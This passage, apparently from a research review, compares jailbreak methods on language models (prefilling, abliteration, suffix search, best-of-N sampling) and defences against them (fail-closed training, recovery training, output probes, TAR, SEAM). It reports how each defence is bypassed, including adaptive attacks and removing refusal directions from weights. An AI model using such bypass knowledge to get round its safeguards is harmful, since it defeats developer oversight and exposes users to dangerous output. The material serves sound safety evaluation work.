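Success rates don't show which attack gives better answers, so the team also compared answers in pairs. For each request, they took the answer their judges rated most helpful from the edited model and the one rated most helpful from the successfully prefilled model, favouring longer answers. They then asked another model, GPT-5.2, which answer was clearer, more complete and deeper, showing it each pair in both orders. On GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.2 preferred the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases. On the Qwen3-Next models, it preferred the edited model's answer in 85.8% of cases for the Instruct version and 92.2% for the Thinking version. With a prefill written specially for the Thinking version, it preferred the prefilled answer in 28.5% of cases, up from about 8%.

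Choosing the best answer probably helped prefilling here as well, since the best of up to 115 answers tends to be better than the best of five. The Qwen3-Next results are more convincing because the edited weights did better despite having fewer answers to choose from. The gap for GPT-OSS might shrink if both attacks had the same number of answers.

### What prefilling does to a model's abilities

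A model that complies may still be less capable than usual. Struppek and colleagues tested this with harmless questions, whose answers are easy to check. GPT-OSS-120B normally solves 96.2% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500. Prefills that skipped its reasoning stage lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every strategy. The three most successful attack strategies across the six main models lowered it by 17.4, 37.7 and 33.9 points.

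Most of this loss comes from skipping the reasoning. The prefill that imitated GPT-OSS's safety review left the reasoning stage in place and lowered scores by only 4.8 points on mathematics and 4.1 on graduate-level science questions. The two Qwen3-Next models, which kept their usual way of answering, lost little or nothing under most strategies, and a few prefills raised their scores slightly. Their larger losses came mainly from prefills that garble the text, which rarely work as attacks.

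GPT-OSS's prefilled answers won most of the paired comparisons, although the same kind of prefill badly damaged its mathematics. GPT-5.2 judged those comparisons on clarity, completeness and depth, and an answer can have all three and still be wrong. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests depend more on facts than on reasoning. That is reasonable for the general questions in ClearHarm, but it would apply less to an attacker who needs the model to work out something new.

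Abliteration can also make a model less capable, but the best evidence for this comes from a much smaller model. Kuo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before abliteration and 67% after. Struppek and colleagues ran their mathematics tests only on prefilled models, so those tests can't be used to compare the damage done by the two attacks.

### How repeated tries raise the success rate

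The phrase "best-of-N" became common after *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which describes an attack that randomly changes a request, for example its letters and capitalization, until some version works. The changes that worked had no clear connection to the content of the request. The phrase now also describes a way of scoring any attack, which counts it as successful if at least one of N tries works.

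The same attack on the same model scores higher when more tries are allowed and one success is enough. If every try has the same probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and a 99.7% chance in 115 tries, the number that Struppek and colleagues allow.

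Real tries don't behave like this, mainly because some requests are much harder to break than others. A success rate of 5% on a single try is an average over requests, and very different situations can produce the same average. Suppose that 5% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. The rate is then 5% however often the attacker tries. The correct formula averages over the requests:

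ASR after N tries = average over requests r of [ 1 − (1 − pᵣ)ᴺ ]

where pᵣ is the chance of success on request r. This table compares three made-up cases.

| How the chance of success varies between requests | 1 try | 5 tries | 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance | 5% | 23% | 99.7% |
| Most requests are near zero and a few are much higher | 5% | 17% | 51% |
| 5% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

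The middle row uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with its two parameters set to 0.2 and 3.8. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same family to predict how often an attack will succeed given many tries. From 100 tries on each of 159 HarmBench requests, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula gave an error of 12 points, because that method treats a request that failed 100 times as having no chance of success, even if its true chance is one in 500.

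The same experiments show that the ranking of attacks can reverse with more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, suffixes written by a specially trained model succeeded more often on the first try than random changes to letters and capitals. The random changes were ahead by the 15th try, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes. An attack that produces more varied prompts may succeed less often at first but eventually succeed on more of the difficult requests.

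Tries can also resemble each other. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models the chance of a harmful answer as

p = min(1, e^(−a − h/T))

Here a stands for how well the model resists that request in general, h for an extra barrier that differs from one rewording to the next, and T for the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more or less random. Ten answers to the same rewording share the same h, so if the first nine fail, the tenth is likely to fail too. Each fresh rewording has a new h. Biroli tested this on models of three to nine billion parameters, using random changes to the input, not prefills. But the five variants of one prefill strategy probably have similar barriers too, so the 115 tries of Struppek and colleagues are equivalent to fewer than 115 independent ones.

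Biroli disagrees with Feng and colleagues about how success grows over very large numbers of tries. In Feng and colleagues' model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks as a fixed power of the number of tries. Biroli argues that the power slowly increases, so a curve fitted to 100 tries would understate the success rate at 10,000. He fitted his model on up to 100 rewordings to predict success at 10,000, and the predictions held up under two automated judges. The disagreement matters little for comparing five tries with 115, since in both models the chance of success varies from one request to another.

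### Why one prefill study reports 20% and another nearly 100%

Kuo and colleagues found that a fixed prefill raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers only from 13% to 20%. Struppek and colleagues report about 98% for the same model with all their prefills. The difference therefore can't come from the choice of model, although that choice can matter a great deal elsewhere, as the gap between Gemma and Qwen shows.

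The number of tries explains most of the difference between the two studies' results. Kuo and colleagues used one fixed prefill, while Struppek and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of 115 answers was harmful. In the latter study, repeating the requests without a prefill broke nearly as many of them, so the prefills added only about five points, close to the seven that Kuo and colleagues found.

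The prefill's wording is the other large factor. Kuo and colleagues used a promise to help that never mentioned the topic of the request. On AdvBench, it got harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B 10% of the time. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also used a single prefill on AdvBench requests, but theirs restated the request, and it got harmful answers from the same model about 75% of the time. This difference fits the result of Struppek and colleagues, who held the judges, models and number of tries constant and found that prefills did far better when they named the topic.

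Differences between judges may account for part of the gap between 10% and 75%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis told their judge to count an answer as compliant if it gave useful help, even after an initial refusal. They had replaced an earlier judge because it tended to mark answers as refusals when the model complied but added a warning. Kuo and colleagues used a judge that returns only yes or no. Differences between judges can't explain the high rates that Struppek and colleagues got, because they required two judges to agree, which lowers the rate.

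Kuo and colleagues' comparison of prefilling with abliteration also gives the two attacks unequal numbers of tries. Their 20% for prefilling comes from one fixed opening, while their 85% for abliteration counts a success in any of 96 settings. Their results on a Llama model protected by SEAM, a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, show how much this matters. One randomly chosen abliteration setting succeeded on 4% of requests, and all 96 together succeeded on 73%. A single setting that the team had picked in advance, using other requests, succeeded on 58%. That 58% is probably the fairest figure to compare with a single prefill, because an attacker can tune an attack once and then reuse it.

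### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Comparing success rates from separate studies can be like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's examples, researchers reported that sampling a model under many settings succeeded on 89% of requests and that optimised suffixes succeeded on 31%. However, the first method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the second had one. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 392 tries is about 98%.

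A fair test would sample the same number of answers for every attack and for plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B 160 plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

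Giving every attack the same number of tries still favours some over others. Fine-tuning and abliteration are done once, and each request then needs only one or two tries, whereas a suffix search may start again for each request. Studies would be more informative if they plotted success against the number of tries and listed preparation separately in hours of computing. Researchers should also choose the best setting or strategy on one set of requests and measure its success on another.

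Attacks should be compared on the same set of harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests and found that some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. In the category for political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request in ten. An attack that gets answers to such harmless requests hasn't broken a safeguard. The choice of requests also affects the ranking, since a fixed opening may suit one kind of request and not another.

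Using the same judge is necessary but not enough, because a judge can make different mistakes on different attacks. Let a be the true success rate, c the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then, on average,

c × a + f × (1 − a)

A judge can be equally accurate on two attacks and still make one look more successful. Suppose both attacks truly succeed half of the time. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers to the first and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of harmful answers to the second and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases. This could easily happen in a comparison of the three attacks, since strings of nonsense in a prompt can lead to nonsense answers,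 which some judges mark as harmful. Different judges can also produce different rates for the same attack. Feng and colleagues found that 1,000 tries with random changes broke Llama-3.1-8B on 97.6% of requests when measured with one judge and 88.0% with another. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

The usefulness of the answers is the hardest thing to hold fixed when comparing attacks. Checking whether a weapons answer is correct takes rare expertise, and publishing the results is risky. Researchers can partly measure usefulness with harmless questions that need similar skills, as Struppek and colleagues did with mathematics and science. They would need to test the suffix, the prefill and the edited weights on the same questions and report accuracy next to the success rate. An attack that succeeds on 90% of requests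 but halves the model's accuracy may be less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds on 70% and leaves accuracy unchanged.

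## Whether training deeper refusals covers both prompts and prefills

Developers have tried to make refusals deeper in two ways. Some train a model to refuse even late in an answer, which should help against prefills. Others train it to refuse through several internal mechanisms, which should help against prompts that weaken one of them. Each kind of training also gives some protection against the other attack, but the amount varies widely between models. A check that runs while the model writes has given the most consistent results against both attacks, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

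### Training against prompts

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the finding that removing a single refusal direction is often enough to make a model comply. They call such a model *fail-open* because it answers when one part of its safety mechanism fails, whereas a *fail-closed* model would still refuse. Jailbreak prompts exploit the same weakness. All six kinds of prompt attack they tested reduced the activity of the refusal direction, in one case by 83%.

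Their training runs in rounds. In each round, a program searches for a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. It then deletes that direction, and all those found in earlier rounds, from the model's activations on harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. If Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far, the deletion turns an activation h into

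h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h

For a toy example, take an activation of three numbers, (3, 2, 4), and suppose that the first two rounds found the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The model then has only (0, 0, 4) to work with, so it has to learn to refuse using the third number. With r for a refusal, x for a harmful request and x′ for a harmless one, training minimises

−log P(r | x, with h′ in place of h) + λ × KL( P_original(· | x′) ‖ P(· | x′) )

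The second term keeps the answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Coalson and Hong set λ to 1 and ran up to ten rounds, then kept the version that did best on a separate set of requests.

The training produced redundancy. On Llama-3-8B, deleting all ten directions from the finished model raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. A variant trained by deleting just the newest direction in each round also learned ten directions, but deleting them all raised the success rate to 97%. Jailbreak prompts still weakened the fail-closed model's first five directions by 10% to 58%, but left enough activity for it to refuse. The other five directions were almost inactive on all the prompts, and Coalson and Hong don't know exactly what the later rounds changed.

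They compared their method with three other kinds of training on five models. *Recovery training*, from Qi and colleagues, uses example answers that begin harmfully and turn back to a refusal. *Latent adversarial training* trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its activations. DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment*, deletes one refusal direction at random layers and positions during training and also makes the model refuse after 20 to 25 harmful tokens. The table gives the average success rate of six prompt attacks.

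| Model | No extra training | Recovery training | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

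Across all five models, fail-closed training averaged 1.6% and latent adversarial training 2.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the fail-closed models complied with more harmless requests, 88.5% on average compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training.

Coalson and Hong also tested prefills, which they describe as a different threat from the one they designed for. They gave each model the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable answer. Attack success, averaged over the five models and all the lengths, fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. It was at most 5.5% on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B. Without Llama-3-8B, the average would be about 6%.

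Llama-3-8B had the best result of the five against prompts and by far the worst against prefills. This may be because the training objective makes refusals more reliable at the start of an answer, where the model has several ways to produce one, but none of the training examples show the model refusing after it has begun to help. It is unclear why the Gemma and Qwen models learned to do so anyway. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training aimed at prefills.

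*ShallowDefend* relies on written text instead of internal directions. Researchers at the University of California, Davis and Microsoft Research train a model to begin every reply by briefly assessing what the user wants and writing a decision to comply or refuse, then to respond accordingly. In one version, the reward needs no judge because each training conversation grew from a request the team already knew was harmful or harmless. The model earns 1 if its last decision is correct and it also writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. Without the reply requirement, the model could collect the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping.

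The training targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. On five sets of such attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. Jailbreaks written by people were harder to stop, and about 41% still worked on the Llama model and 25% on the Qwen model. Wrongful refusals also rose, from 7.2% to 26.4% for the Qwen model on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

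An attacker who can prefill can also write the decision. The team simulated this by forcing the decision to be "comply". Untrained models that were only instructed to use the format became much less safe, but the trained models stayed much safer than them, so the training had changed the replies as well as the decisions. In a harder test, the team forced the decision to be "refuse" and then added the first few tokens of a real harmful reply. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model's protection faded gradually as the prefill grew, while the trained Qwen model was no safer than the untrained one at longer prefills.

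ShallowDefend excludes this attacker from its *threat model*, the set of attackers a defence is meant to stop. It considers only people who control the user's messages and nothing else. That is reasonable for a chat service, but less so for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, since anyone can download them and write whatever they like into the assistant's turn.

### Training against prefills

Recovery training stopped almost all short prefill attacks in the original experiments on Llama-2-7B. Later tests by other teams show that it protects unevenly against prompt-based attacks. In the table above, it did about as well as newer methods on three models but hardly helped Gemma-2-9B. FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words in a request and asks the model to restore it, succeeded 82% of the time on that model both before and after the training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues,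 2025) reports that AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreak prompts over many generations, succeeded 94% of the time against a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B and 92% of the time against the original.

Coalson and Hong examined Gemma's internal activity to find out why. FlipAttack cut activity along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored that activity as the model wrote its answer, the attack's success rate fell to 0%, while adding a random signal of the same size left it at 80%. So the model had learned to refuse later in an answer but still depended on one direction to do it. This is probably the clearest evidence that a model can have one kind of depth without the other.

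Recovery training can also reduce a model's usefulness more than the original experiments suggested. Coalson and Hong found that recovery-trained Llama-3-8B complied with only 26% of 50 XSTest questions, down from 98%, and that its conversation score fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. A model that refuses most requests that sound dangerous will resist almost any jailbreak, so some of the low success rates in the table reflect caution rather than better judgement.

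Recovery training is also weaker against long prefills. The original tests used at most 40 harmful tokens. When Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B with 500, the recovery-trained model refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, compared with about 1% or less for the original model. After 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the recovery-trained model's refusals after a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. The earlier finding that recovery training limits the damage from harmless fine-tuning came from tests with plain requests, which a model can refuse at the first word.

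*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* proposes a different way to strengthen the later parts of an answer. Its researchers compare a chat model with its base model at every position and look for *base-favoured tokens*, those to which the base model gives a higher probability. Most turn out to be punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful content. The researchers read them as places where safety training was left unfinished. They then train the model to match a teacher whose score for each token v is

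teacher(v) = 1.2 × aligned(v) − 0.2 × base(v)

and add a penalty on the scores of the 100 most base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts. Suppose that the aligned model gives a token a score of 2 and the base model gives it 3. The teacher's score is 1.8, which is lower than either. If the numbers are the other way round, the teacher's score is 3.2, which is higher than either. In other words, the teacher exaggerates whatever safety training changed.

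The interpretation is open to doubt. Tokens that the base model favours are by definition those that later training made less likely. Some must exist wherever the two models differ, so they don't by themselves show that safety training stopped too early. The method can still work without that explanation, since carrying a change further at every position is a sensible way to make shallow training deeper.

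| Model | Prefill success before | Prefill success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

General ability hardly changed on any of the four models. On Llama-2-7B, recovery training did about as well as the other method, at 0.8%, so we can learn little about the harder cases from comparing the two. Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to break with a prefill.

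The researchers also used the method to repair models that had become less safe during harmless fine-tuning. Prefills succeeded 47.4% of the time before the fine-tuning and 44.5% after the repair, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% for three other ways of preserving safety. The repaired models were therefore about as resistant to prefills as they had been before the fine-tuning, but they were still easy to attack.

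The evidence on prompts comes from one attack on one model. Adversarial suffixes succeeded against Llama-2-7B 51.0% of the time before the training and 0.4% after it, while recovery training brought the rate down to 1.6%. Success against the original model varied between the five runs with a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so the gap between 0.4% and 1.6% is not meaningful. These results don't show whether the method would stop a persuasive prompt.

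### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues add a step to the software that runs the model, without changing the weights. A chat model normally decides whether to refuse at the *assistant header*, the marker that opens its turn. Safety training has made that marker a cue for refusing harmful requests. They found that inserting the marker again partway through an answer makes the model reassess all the preceding text, including its own answer so far.

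*Any-Depth Alignment* presents two methods based on this effect. One, called rethinking, needs no training. The software pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation so far. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the answer stops and the user gets the refusal. Otherwise the software discards the copy and the original answer continues.

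The second version reads the activations at the inserted header, before the model writes anything more, and passes them to a linear probe that estimates whether the text is harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained each probe on about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, sampled every 25 tokens, and it classified more than 99.5% of the test examples correctly. Reading the activations at the header was essential because, as an answer grew longer, harmful and harmless text became easier to tell apart there and harder to tell apart at the last ordinary token. This fits the finding of Yang, Zhao and Li that signals of refusal and harm fade as a prefill continues. The model seems to retain the information, but ordinary text doesn't elicit it as the header does.

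To test very long prefills, the team needed long harmful answers, which well-trained models seldom write. They fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's service until it complied with every harmful request in four test sets. Its answers averaged over 3,500 tokens, and the team used the beginnings of these answers as prefills for other models. The probe version kept refusal rates close to 100% on all the open-weight models with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B with 500-token prefills on two of the four sets.

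| Defence on Gemma-2-9B | Refused, AdvBench | Refused, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| External filter (IBM's Granite Guardian) | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 100% | 99.7% |

An ordinary external filter did nearly as well as the probe, so the probe's main advantage is speed. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the probe can check it in about 25 milliseconds at any length. A filter that reads a 10,000-token answer from the beginning takes almost half a second.

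Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. Outsiders can't read its activations, so the team used the rethinking version, which raised refusals to more than 95%, even with 500-token prefills. Brůna and colleagues reported a 1% success rate for short prefills on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models differ, but Sonnet 4's low refusal rate suggests that this figure may not hold for longer prefills, since a model that resists an agreeable opening may still continue a long passage that is already harmful.

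It is unclear how much the long prefills matter in practice, because an attacker who can supply 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer already has most of that answer. The test is more informative about a model that has been jailbroken and is partway through a long reply. The scoring is also crude. For models without a separate check, the team searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal words, so a model that changed the subject would count as having failed.

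The probe carried over to prompts better than recovery training did. Zhang and colleagues ran the suffix search of Zou and colleagues and three programs that rewrite requests, and used the probe to check the answers every 25 tokens. The attacks' average success rate on Gemma-2-9B fell from over 50% to 2%, and two of the rewriting programs never succeeded on Llama-2-7B. The false alarm rate was 0.4% on XSTest and at most 1.8% on seven ordinary benchmarks for Gemma-2-9B. The team argues that the probe works because a prompt can change how an answer begins but can't make a harmful answer harmless. Anthropic's output classifiers rely on the same principle.

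The probe also still worked after fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps of harmless training, it caught more than 99% of 100-token prefills on Gemma-2-9B, and after harmful training it caught about 90%. This is some evidence that a provider's probe would keep working on a customer's fine-tuned model, though the training was light and the models were small.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the weights can modify the model or remove the inserted headers, and they recommend the method for services that run the model on their own servers. A company that sells access to an open-weight model and accepts prefills, as DeepSeek does, could use it. A provider could also stop accepting prefills, which is simpler but doesn't help once a prompt has got the model to start answering. In either case, some harmful tokens may reach the user before the next check.

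### Attacks that respond to the defence

A defence can look strong because the attacks in the test were built for a different model. Latent adversarial training gives a clean example. Where h stands for a model's activations and δ for a disturbance of limited size, it looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(θ, h + δ) ]

The inner step finds the disturbance that does the most harm, and the outer step trains the model to behave well despite it. This is meant to make the model robust to attacks that nobody has listed in advance.

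Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied an early version of this to Llama-2-7B and then removed refusal directions from the result. The trained model resisted directions computed from other versions of Llama-2-7B better than the ordinary chat model did. But when the researchers removed a direction computed from the trained model itself, that model refused only 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the ordinary chat model under the same attack. The margins of error overlap, so the trained model may not be worse, but it was clearly no better. Testing only with directions from other models would have suggested that it was. Training with disturbances to the token embeddings did help, and the resulting model refused 38.1% of requests.

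Two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between the trained model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the ordinary chat model. Abbas and colleagues had expected the disturbances to spread refusal across many directions. The direction taken from the trained model was also the most effective against all three versions. Coalson and Hong found a similar gap between attacks with a later form of latent adversarial training. Prompt attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 3.3% on Gemma-2-2B, but removing a refusal direction computed by averaging succeeded 51.5% and 56.5% of the time. On Gemma-2-9B, the same removal never succeeded.

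*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks tuned to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks therefore shows mainly that those particular attacks no longer work.

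By that standard, the evidence for fail-closed training is better than most. Coalson and Hong ran three of their six prompt attacks afresh against every defended model, including the suffix search and PAIR. PAIR succeeded at most 4.0% of the time against their fail-closed models, while its highest success rate against each of the other defences ranged from 17.5% to 31.5%. They also ran Best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly changes each request, for up to 7,200 attempts.

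| Training | Llama-2-7B, 7,200 attempts | Gemma-2-2B, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 82% |
| Recovery training | 58% | 12% |
| Latent adversarial training | 20% | 10% |
| DeepRefusal | 24% | 8% |
| Fail-closed training | 14% | 12% |

However, none of these attacks was designed to target several refusal mechanisms. An attacker who knew about them could search for a prompt that weakens all of them at once. ShallowDefend is further from the standard because its test conversations were scripted in advance, so the attacker's messages didn't change in response to the model. The researchers list this as an open limitation. The main tests of Any-Depth Alignment used standard versions of four attacks, which are designed to get an agreeable answer, not to fool the probe.

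Even the same attack on the same defence can give very different results. Three teams have run the suffix search against recovery-trained Llama-2-7B. Qi and colleagues measured 19.0% success on AdvBench requests, Coalson and Hong 3.5%, and the incomplete-learning researchers 1.6%. Their figures for the original model were proportionally much closer, at 65.6%, 58.0% and 51.0%. The requests and judges differed, and the search is unreliable, so a single low figure for suffixes is weak evidence that a defence works.

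The prefill tests are the least adaptive, because nobody tailored a prefill to a defended model. Zhang and colleagues inserted answers written by another model, and the other teams used short stock openings or the start of an existing harmful reply. When Struppek and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-120B in its reasoning stage, one tailored prefill did far better than all their general strategies combined. The success rates reported against these defences therefore probably underestimate how well prefills can work.

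## Whether tamper-resistant training also stops simpler attacks

Training that protects a model against fine-tuning doesn't reliably protect it against abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of the weights without any training. It seems to make prefilling less successful, but the main test used a single weak prefill. Most of the evidence concerns TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Both are designed to resist a stronger attacker than those in the previous section, one who has the weights and can keep training the model for as long as they can pay for the computing.

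### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, either refusals or suppressed knowledge. In each round, the program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original model so that the next attacked copy will be safer. With θ for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, training minimises

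λ₁ × E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over several simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two parts. L_TR is low if the model is still safe after the attack. L_retain protects ordinary ability:

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

Here x is harmless text, L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss, and the last term is the squared distance between the model's activations on x and its activations on x before this training.

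Computing the exact gradient for the first part would require backpropagating through every step of the simulated attack. The team instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights as an approximation.

The team found that a version of L_TR that maximises *entropy* worked better than the more obvious choice, which is the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed. Entropy measures how evenly the attacked model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With only four options, a model that put 97% on the right one would have an entropy of about 0.17, and a model that gave each of them 25% would have 1.39, the maximum. When the team used the sign-reversed loss, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell back to a low level. When they used entropy, the attacker made no progress at any point in the simulated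 attack.

The team used TAR to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of three hazardous subjects, then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on each resulting model, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. It includes RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, for comparison.

| Subject | Original model | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General ability, original and with TAR |
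|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The attacks recovered nearly everything that RMU had suppressed but very little of what TAR had suppressed. TAR held up less consistently against LoRA and similar methods, and against learning rates unlike those used in its training. It also lowered the model's general ability by about 11 points on average, a large drop for a model of this size.

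TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts from HarmBench succeeded on average 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR's reputation for tamper resistance therefore comes mostly from the experiments with suppressed knowledge, but the tests with simpler attacks below used a version trained to refuse.

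Tamirisa and colleagues say they considered only attackers who fine-tune the model, not those who write jailbreak prompts, and they suggest defending against both as future work.

### Making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) proposed SEAM in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. They argue that earlier safeguards only slow harmful fine-tuning, since the gradient on harmful data still points towards a more harmful model, and an attacker can compensate with a higher learning rate or more data. SEAM tries to make the model lose its general abilities when an attacker follows that gradient.

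Let g_a be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. An attacker takes a step of size η against g_a. To a first approximation, the loss on ordinary tasks then changes by

−η × ‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cos(g_a, g_b)

where cos is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose that both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.1. If the cosine is 0.8, the attacker's step lowers the loss on ordinary tasks by 0.08, so the model improves at both. If it is −0.8, the same step raises that loss by 0.08. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible. The full objective is

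L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α × L_up(θ) + β × cos(g_a, g_b)

The first term, L_ul, is the loss on harmful answers with its sign reversed, and minimising it makes those answers less likely. An attacker then needs more steps to bring them back, and each step does more damage to the model. The team took a logarithm of this term so that it doesn't wreck the model during the defence. L_up trains the model to respond to the same harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. The team set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

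Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives of the loss for billions of weights, so the team estimates the result by computing ordinary gradients at two nearby settings of the weights and taking the difference.

Wang and colleagues report that light fine-tuning attacks on SEAM models produce little harmful behaviour, while heavy ones make the models useless. Their threat model covers supervised fine-tuning, including LoRA, by someone who holds the weights. It doesn't cover attacks that compute no gradients, and such attacks don't trigger this damage.

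### Prefilling and abliteration on protected models

To test both safeguards against that attacker, Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then attacked these models with their generic prefill, with abliteration using any of 96 settings, and with both together.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
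|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% or 77% | 38% |

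SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration. The attack also didn't trigger SEAM's self-destruction. The attacker got a model that complied and was about as capable as before, with its MMLU score falling only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

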